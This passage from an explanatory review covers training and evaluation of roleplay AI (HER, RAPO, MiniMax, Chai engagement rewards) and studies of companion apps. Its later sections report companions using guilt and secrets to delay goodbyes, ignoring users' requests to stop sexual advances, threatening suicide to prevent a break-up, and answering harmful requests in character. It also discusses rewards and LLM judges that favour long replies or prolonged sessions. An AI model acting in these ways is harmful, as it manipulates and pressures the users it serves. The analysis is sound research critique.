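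Du and colleagues report that the teacher model, which labelled the training pairs, agreed with experts on 80.5% of 50 test pairs, but no whole number of pairs out of 50 gives that percentage. It would fit 161 of the full 200 pairs, which include the 150 they used to refine the teacher's prompt.

Most of the improvement on CoSER came from imitation:

| Stage | CoSER | MiniMax's Role-Play Bench |
|---|---|---|
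| Qwen3-32B | 22.9 | 50.8 |
| After imitation | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.1 | 65.7 |

The paper's headline improvements of 30.26% and 14.97% are point differences between the first and last rows. Reinforcement learning accounts for 2.2 and 7.3 of those points, respectively.

On Role-Play Bench, 5.9 points of the 7.3-point gain come from the Worlds category, which covers faults such as repetition and contradiction. The score for staying in character hardly changed (69.4 before training, 69.0 after), and the score for avoiding abrupt plot turns fell from 75.6 to 69.1. The learned reward seems to have made the text cleaner and less repetitive more than it improved the portrayal.

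### HER's ties to MiniMax

Ten of the 14 researchers behind HER list MiniMax as an affiliation, and they reported results on the company's own benchmark, Role-Play Bench. CoSER isn't fully independent either, because three of the HER researchers helped create it. The choice of benchmark affects the rank of MiniMax's own model, M2-her, which came first on Role-Play Bench and sixth on CoSER. HER came eighth on both, so these ties didn't give it a high rank, but its training principles and Role-Play Bench may favour the same qualities, which could enlarge the measured gain.

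The paper is also unclear about whether its data came from users. An appendix describes behavioural feedback that a data team collected during normal deployment, but the ethics statement denies any use of user data or signals derived from users. Both could be true if the feedback came from paid annotators, as it does in MiniMax's own training.

### RAPO: more credit for words that depend on the card

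In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that models kept producing stock gestures and phrases even as their rewards rose. GRPO reinforces every part of a high-scoring reply equally. If Pell narrows his eyes and calls the player "my dear" in such a reply, the stock gesture gets as much credit as his own manner of speech.

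RAPO, or role-aware policy optimisation, gives the two different weights. At each word, it measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next, once with the character card and once without. The measure is entropy:

> H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of each possible word, and H is zero when one word is certain. Suppose Pell has just said "Good evening, my". Without the card, four words are equally likely, so H is 1.39. With the card, "dear" has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, so H is 0.17.

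The difference of 1.22 is above RAPO's threshold of 0.1, so the word counts as specific to the role. Training multiplies the update for this word by 1.2 if the whole reply scored above its group's average, and by 0.9 if it scored below. Training therefore reinforces Pell's own phrases more when a reply does well and penalizes them less when it does badly.

The measure can miss an obvious effect of the card. If "friend" had a probability of 97% without the card and "dear" had 97% with it, the two entropies would be equal, and "dear" would count as generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A large difference in entropy also doesn't show that a word suits the character, since the card might make the model confident of the wrong word.

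The model first writes out what the other person wants, how the character feels and what the character is trying to achieve. The reward combines an automatic check of the format with an LLM judge's scores for this reasoning and for the reply. Training Qwen2.5-7B in this way gave these CoSER results, out of 100:

| Training | Average | Character fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| CPO | 41.9 | 28.7 |
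| GRPO | 45.8 | 34.5 |
| RAPO | 47.7 | 37.5 |
| Imitation of CoSER dialogues | 49.0 | 45.2 |

CPO and GRPO raised the average score but lowered fidelity, and RAPO only kept fidelity at its starting level. The reward may not be the only cause of these changes, because the untrained model didn't write out its reasoning before answering. Fidelity results also varied between models. RAPO raised fidelity from 35.7 to 39.3 for Qwen3-4B, but GRPO did slightly better than RAPO for Llama 3.1 8B.

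CPO's low score reverses the result Ye and colleagues reported. Xu and colleagues used a different judge, five replies per group rather than 16, and English rather than Chinese. The benefit of comparative scoring may depend on these choices.

Imitation training scored highest on CoSER, but on CharacterBench it scored below the untrained model, while RAPO scored above the untrained model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the imitation data and the CoSER test. But their own method shares some of that advantage, because 25,000 of its 30,000 training examples came from HER's dataset, which Du and colleagues had built from CoSER.

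RAPO also preserved more variety. Under GRPO, the model's entropy fell steadily towards zero in the first 150 steps, while under RAPO it stayed much higher. Entropy fell under RAPO too when Xu and colleagues removed the lighter penalty for role-specific words in poor replies.

### Rewards that a program can check

The format check in RAPO is a verifiable reward because a program confirms that the required markers and headings are present and gives the reply almost no credit if they aren't. Other researchers have looked for ways to check the content of the roleplay too. RAIDEN-R1 (2025) uses GRPO with a verifiable reward to improve a model's awareness of its role. Du and colleagues group it with two similar methods, CogDual and MOA, and object that these rely on checkable keywords or fixed principles. They argue that such criteria can't adapt to the scene and that a model can learn to exploit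 them.

Pell's card shows how far a program could get:

| Quality | Possible check | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the card | Contains "forty" when the player asks about the debt | He recites the sum in a flat voice |
| Manner of speech | Contains "my dear" and no listed swear words | He says "my dear" in every sentence |
| Historical setting | Contains no listed inventions from after 1790 | He describes a carriage that runs on rails by steam |
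| The player's request for no spiders | Doesn't contain "spider" | Something with eight legs drops from the ceiling |

Checks can also reject good replies. If the player asks how much is owed, Pell might answer, "You know the sum, my dear. I should like to hear you say it." The line fits the card and is more menacing than a number, but it fails the first check.

A program can check facts, formats, banned words and some kinds of repetition, but not whether Pell is frightening, his patience feels real, or the scene justifies his forgiveness. It can also detect an exact safeword, but someone still has to judge whether the next reply eases the scene.

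These checks work best as a minimum standard, as in RAPO, where the judge scores content only if the format passes. Containing "forty" can then qualify a reply for judging, but it doesn't count as good acting.

### How MiniMax trains on annotators' behaviour

MiniMax takes its reward from people's behaviour. The company first trained M2-her on synthetic conversations to reduce errors, then began what it calls online preference learning:

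1. Annotators talk to the models inside the app, acting as users. MiniMax records when they like, dislike or regenerate a reply, how long they stay and how many turns they take.
2. It groups the annotators by activity, style of interaction and time of day, and estimates which signals reflect satisfaction.
3. It discards signals that favour text below a minimum quality, such as a garbled reply that made someone laugh.
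4. It trains the model on the remaining data and stops when variety drops sharply.
5. It puts the new model in the app, and the annotators start again.

The grouping matters because a raw average can favour a model for irrelevant reasons. Suppose annotators stay for 40 minutes at night and 20 during the day, whichever model they use. If model A gets 80% of its sessions at night and model B only 20%, their averages will be 36 and 24 minutes. Comparing the models separately for night and day sessions removes the difference.

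After these corrections, MiniMax found that session length predicted satisfaction well and the number of turns predicted it less well. But annotators are doing a job, so one who stays with Pell for an hour may just be finishing a shift, and grouping by time of day wouldn't remove that problem. The quality filter also involves a choice, because a player may enjoy writing that MiniMax considers poor.

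Training tends to overfit quickly, often by the second pass through the data (epoch). The model then fits peculiarities of the collected signals that don't carry over to new conversations, and its replies converge on a few safe patterns. To catch this, MiniMax monitors entropy, which falls when the model has fewer likely replies. But entropy also falls when the model learns to avoid a fault, such as letting Pell swear, so a person would have to read samples to tell whether the model had corrected its faults or lost variety.

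MiniMax gives no scores from before and after preference learning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this step helped. M2-her's first place on Role-Play Bench and its 14th place on PALATE both reflect the whole training process.

### When language models supply both reward and result

In most of these experiments, one language model supplied the reward and another measured the gain. This is circular if both models share a bias that people don't have. Suppose people are indifferent between the old and new versions of Pell, but the judge model picks the longer reply 70% of the time. If training makes the new version's reply longer in 90% of comparisons, the new version will win 66% of them (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

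In experiments by Ye and colleagues, average reply length soon reached the maximum without a length penalty. Models trained with DPO scored higher than those trained with CPO on both CharacterEval and CharacterBench, but their replies averaged the maximum length of 128 tokens (word pieces). Ye and colleagues suspect that the judges' bias toward long replies inflated those scores.

Using a different judge for the final test helps only if it has different biases. HER's policy and its final CoSER judge both came from the Qwen3 family. RAPO's reward came from Qwen3-30B and its CoSER scores from GPT-4o-mini. This is safer, but both models could still favour polished or wordy prose. Even on pairs of conversations where all five human annotators agreed, DeepSeek-R1 as a judge matched them 73.9% of the time, and it was less accurate where they disagreed.

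Human comparisons provide some independent evidence, but they answer different questions:

| Method | What people compared | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChARM | The trained 32B model and three commercial models | Whether the new reward caused the advantage |
| CPO | CPO, GRPO and the starting model | How large the benefit is, given only 50 scenarios |
| HER | Pairs of replies, to check the labels and judges | Whether people prefer the model after reinforcement learning |
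| RAPO | RAPO, the untrained models and other training methods | Whether people would agree without the reward's criteria |
| MiniMax's preference learning | No published before-and-after comparison | How much the training helped |

Xu and colleagues asked five doctoral candidates to compare conversations from 20 CoSER scenes for each of three models. RAPO won 70% of comparisons with the untrained models and 55% to 60% of those with other reinforcement learning methods. However, the annotators judged the conversations on the same four qualities that the reward model had used to score replies. The results therefore show that people can see improvement in those qualities, but they are weaker evidence that players would enjoy the conversations more.

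A more convincing test would have people compare replies from the model just before and just after reinforcement learning, using new characters and without the reward's rubric. The paired replies should be similar in length, or the researchers should report separate results for the pairs that are. Small gains take many comparisons to detect. If comparisons are independent and there are no ties, it takes about 400 for a 55% win rate to be two standard errors above an even split, and about 100 for a 60% win rate.

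Researchers could also repeat the test at several points during training. If the judge's preference for the new model kept growing while people's stayed level, training would be fitting the model to the judge's preferences rather than people's, and the developer should stop training. Some of the test conversations should include a player who asks for a pause, because people might prefer the trained Pell overall even if training had made him less likely to pause when asked.

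## Evidence from deployed roleplay products

People who use roleplay apps choose their own characters, return to them for months and leave when they like. Annotators and simulated users reproduce little of this behavior. MiniMax, which is in its third year of tuning models for its apps Talkie and Xingye, has described how people use them. Its claims are unaudited, and it gives no figures for most of them.

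Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models mainly with A/B tests. In these tests, one group of users gets the old model, another gets the new one, and the developer compares how long people talk and whether they keep using the app. MiniMax often waited a week or more for a statistically significant result. Testing whether people keep using the app takes even longer. If 10% of users are still active after a month and a better model would raise that to 11%, each group needs about 7,500 people for the difference to be twice its standard error. The test also takes at least a month, however many people are recruited.

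Long-term users were a further problem because a new model changed how the characters they knew spoke. Even when MiniMax considered the new model better, users complained on social media or switched back to the old version. Suppose a player has spent six months with a dry, humourless Pell, and a new model has him making jokes. A judge who has only the card might prefer the new Pell, even though the player has lost the character they knew.

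An A/B test on existing users therefore measures the quality of the new model and the shock of the change together. MiniMax eventually built a way to test models only on characters new to the user. This removes the shock, but it also leaves out the long relationships that a companion app depends on. The company later developed Role-Play Bench to compare models without waiting for users.

Average results can also hide losses among small groups of users. MiniMax found that even characters with a small following kept loyal users, who valued their quirks. Suppose a new model raises retention by 1 percentage point among 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points among the 5% who like unusual characters. Average retention still rises by 0.45 points, so the new model would look better in an A/B test.

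### What a click or a long session means

Talkie's users can press "regenerate" to get a different reply to the same message. According to MiniMax, they press it mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love. The company concludes that they want the perfect version of an important moment, so the reply they replace may be competent. A player who has waited three weeks for a character to admit what he did may read five versions of the admission before choosing one.

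MiniMax gives no reason why session duration predicted its annotators' satisfaction better than the number of turns did, but reading time could explain it. A player who spends 40 minutes on 12 long exchanges with Pell may be absorbed in the story. Another may send 30 short messages in 10 minutes, most of them reminding Pell that the player has already paid. Of the two measures, only duration ranks the first session higher. But a session can also be long because the player left the phone on a table.

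The company also saw the number of turns fall sharply after turn 20, which it attributes to novelty wearing off. But most models on Role-Play Bench also got worse after turn 20, so users may have left because the replies got worse. An experiment could separate these explanations by switching some users to a stronger model at turn 20.

### Chai's experiments with engagement

An early attempt to use such signals as a reward came from Chai, another app where people talk to characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating and are more likely to return. They labelled old replies automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it:

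> label = 1 if the user answered the reply, 0 if the conversation ended there

A small reward model learned to predict this label. The chatbot, a version of GPT-J 6B trained on novels, stayed the same. It wrote four replies to each new message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

Irvine and colleagues compared this system with the same chatbot without the reward model. The best version increased average conversation length by 70%. In tests that followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days, retention rose by more than 30%. These are relative gains over a chatbot that is very weak by current standards, so we can't use them to predict what the method would add to a modern one. They do show that a simple signal from users can change user behaviour on a live app.

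The retention result is some evidence that users weren't just spending longer correcting mistakes, but it doesn't show why they came back. A player who talks to Pell for an hour every night may love the story, may have become dependent on it, or may have tried to leave several times, only for Pell to keep the conversation going.

Chai's label doesn't distinguish these cases, and it counts the last reply of every conversation as a failure. If the player says good night and Pell says good night back, his reply gets a 0. If he instead says, "Before you go, my dear, there is something your father never told you," and the player answers, the reply gets a 1. An angry answer would count as much as a delighted one. The label would reward a model for delaying goodbyes, though Irvine and colleagues don't report that theirs learned to do so.

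They also tried a label that counts every regenerated reply as unsatisfactory, which is the opposite of how MiniMax interprets regeneration. If MiniMax is right about Talkie's users, a model trained on this label could learn to avoid confessions and other big moments, because those are the replies users regenerate most.

Users who have longer sessions may not have more of them. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that among users of Zo, an older chatbot, the 10% with the longest average conversations had fewer sessions than other users. But an average over one or two sessions varies more than an average over fifty, so the highest averages will tend to belong to people with few sessions, even if conversation length has no effect on whether they return.

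### Characters that delay a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tests what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. It audits six popular apps, including Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and Chai. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Of the 1,200 farewells, 37% got a reply that used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret.

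The 37% rate for these tactics applies only to conversations in which the user says goodbye, and most end without one. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots and one of the audited apps, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. If the same were true of all six apps, a user would meet one of these tactics in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The rate could be higher among devoted users, since people who exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

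De Freitas and colleagues then ran controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A developer who trains on session length could therefore reward replies that annoy users and eventually drive them away.

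A message counter would also record another turn both when Pell blocks the door to the player's character, as the story requires, and when Pell ignores a player who has to get up for work.

### Complaints about Replika

In most of the pressure tests described earlier, a user pushes the character, but complaints about companion apps often describe a character that keeps pushing after the user has objected. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied such complaints about Replika, a companion app, in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*.

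They started with 154,315 English-language reviews from the American Google Play Store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023, and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They removed very short reviews and those longer than 68 tokens, 51,730 in all.
2. A program that classifies sentiment picked out 35,105 negative reviews from the rest.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot.
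4. Human annotators read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, which left 800.

Two researchers developed 13 codes from the reviews, seven for what had happened and six for users' concerns and reactions. They practised coding on three separate samples, each a tenth of the reviews, and discussed disagreements until their agreement was at least substantial (kappa of 0.64 or higher). One of them then coded the rest.

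The code for persistent misbehaviour applied to 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%). Users described sexual advances that continued after they had said "no" or "stop", or had mentioned that they were in a relationship. The code's definition covers any persistent inappropriate behaviour, so some of the 177 reviews may not mention an explicit refusal. Another 317 reviews were too vague to classify by context. Of the remaining 483, 37% described persistent misbehaviour.

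Another code, applied to 85 reviews, covers failed controls. Some users had marked replies as bad or told the chatbot to stop, without effect. Others had set the relationship type to friend or brother and still received advances. The relationship type is part of the role a roleplay model is given, so a flirtatious "brother" breaches both a role limit and a user limit.

The reviews also describe faults that might not appear in a transcript of the conversation. In 93 of them, users complained that the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue. An LLM judge given only the character's lines would have no record of the payment screen.

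Product changes seem to have affected the number of complaints. Replika's avatars became able to send selfies around September 2022, and complaints about sexual behaviour rose. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when the app extended erotic selfies to male avatars. (The text gives December 2023, but the data end two months earlier.) After Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, the developers restricted sexual roleplay, and complaints fell. Press coverage of the scandal may also have prompted some reviews, so the features may not have caused every change.

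De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which other users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. As with MiniMax's new models, correcting a character for some users took a familiar one away from others. Letting each user set limits could avoid some of this conflict, but only if the model stays within them.

None of these percentages measures how common the fault is among Replika's users. The 177 reviews are 0.11% of the original 154,315, but few people write reviews, and those who do are often unhappy. The method could also have missed complaints, because people checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged, not the other 34,000. The length limit may have removed some of the most detailed accounts. The reviews do show that users encountered this fault repeatedly over several years, in a product that offered ways to stop it.

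### Companions that resist a break-up

Interviews can provide some of the detail that short reviews lack. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25 years old. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats, so the researchers could read some of the companions' exact words.

In the most serious case, a character on Character.AI called the user an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, he replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She told the interviewers that this had frightened her, although she knew he wasn't real.

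Another user had based this character on one in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have been faithful to the character. A judge who scored only fidelity could have given it full marks. But a card that describes a possessive lover doesn't show that the person who opens the chat wants to be threatened. The user who received the threat hadn't read the book, and the character had seemed like a gentleman at first. Unlike a player who writes their own card, she may not have known what she had agreed to.

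Other participants described different kinds of pressure:

- One companion became jealous of a woman's real boyfriend, so she began calling the boyfriend her best friend. When she visited him, the app sent notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it.
- A second companion turned every subject towards sex. When the user objected, he answered that sexuality was part of his nature.
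- A third blocked his user whenever they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

The second companion's answer shows how a model playing a role can treat an objection as part of the story. The user was complaining about the model's behaviour, and the model replied as though they were lovers quarrelling. The exchange resembles the doorstep scene, except that here the user's meaning was fairly plain.

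Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these companions to hold on to their users. Their interviews are better evidence of how the companions behave than of what companies designed them to do. At least five of the 16 participants were using general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Ending each reply with a question, which Chen and Hiniker count as coaxing, might come from training a model to be helpful. The suicide threat might come from the character's description, from novels in the model's training data or from a reward for longer sessions. To find out, researchers could run the same model with different character descriptions and say goodbye to each character.

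Sixteen interviews also can't show how common these experiences are. One participant reported a suicide threat, which would be consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 30% even if the 16 had been a random sample. They were volunteers, and Chen and Hiniker recruited some of them because they had posted about their relationships online.

### An audit of 16 platforms

Researchers can avoid relying on volunteers by questioning the characters directly. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (NDSS 2026 security symposium), Wei, Zhang and Tyson questioned characters on 16 popular services, including Character.AI, JanitorAI, PolyBuzz and Talkie. They chose the 100 most popular characters on each service and 100 others at random from its default listing, about 3,200 in total.

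The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 16 categories, such as fraud, illegal activities and adult content. Wei and colleagues used its 5,000 "attack-enhanced" questions, which are harder to answer safely. They asked each character 50 of them, which covered the whole set twice on each platform. A language model called MD-Judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, and answers rated 3 or higher counted as unsafe.

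On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The platforms' rates ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to about 80% for Joyland, while every general model stayed below 25%. Even characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content failed 46% of the questions in that category.

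Some kinds of character were less safe than others. The table compares them with the average for their own platform, in percentage points:

| Feature | Less safe | Safer |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Villains, gang members, sex workers and adult content creators: each more than 15 points worse | Teachers, doctors and police: among the ten safest groups |
| Personality | Cruel, vain or corrupt: about 13 points worse | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic: about 10 points better |
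| Relationship to the user | Enemy: 8 points worse | Friend or acquaintance: 4 to 5 points better |
| Feelings about the user | Dislike: 5 points worse | Liking: 2 points better |

The character's race made almost no difference. Popular characters were significantly less safe than the random ones on half of the platforms.

Pell would probably be on the less safe side. But the platform mattered more than these traits. Joyland and LoveScape were about 41 points apart, compared with about 23 points between cruel and humble characters. On a platform with an average unsafe rate of 65%, a humble character would still answer about 55% of the questions unsafely. Villainous cards therefore can't explain most of the gap between the platforms and the general models.

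The audit can't separate the other possible causes of the gap. The platforms use different underlying models, often with extra training for roleplay, and the general models answered without playing a character. Giving the same 200 character cards to GPT-4o would show how much of the gap comes from playing a role.

Wei and colleagues also trained a program to identify the less safe characters from their traits. It reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of less safe characters the program finds with the share of its warnings that are right. They left out characters whose scores fell between the average and one standard deviation above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is about a third of all characters, and the hardest ones to classify. The program would probably make more mistakes if a platform used it on every character.

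The 65.1% figure doesn't mean two thirds of ordinary replies are unsafe. Few players ask Pell for a detailed plan to commit fraud, and the researchers chose questions likely to draw out harmful answers. They also put each question to a character twice in a row and judged the two answers together, which gave the character two chances to fail. On the other hand, every question began a new chat, so the audit would miss a character that becomes less careful over weeks. It also couldn't detect the faults Replika's users described, because nobody in the test asked a character to stop.

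An unsafe rating also means different things for different questions. Pell may not breach any limit by insulting the player in a scene the player requested, but if he gives working instructions for stealing from a real bank account, they are just as useful to a thief when given in character. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fiction needs bad characters, and their categories distinguish toxic language from help with crime. A developer would learn more from separate rates for these categories than from the total.

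### Legal duties that apply to every character

Some platform limits are now law, and a card's author can't remove them. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also regularly tell users that they aren't talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires reminders to take a break and measures to prevent sexually explicit images. These duties apply even if Pell is instructed never to leave the story, though an app could show the notices outside his lines. Neither law,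 as passed, specifies how a character must respond to a goodbye.
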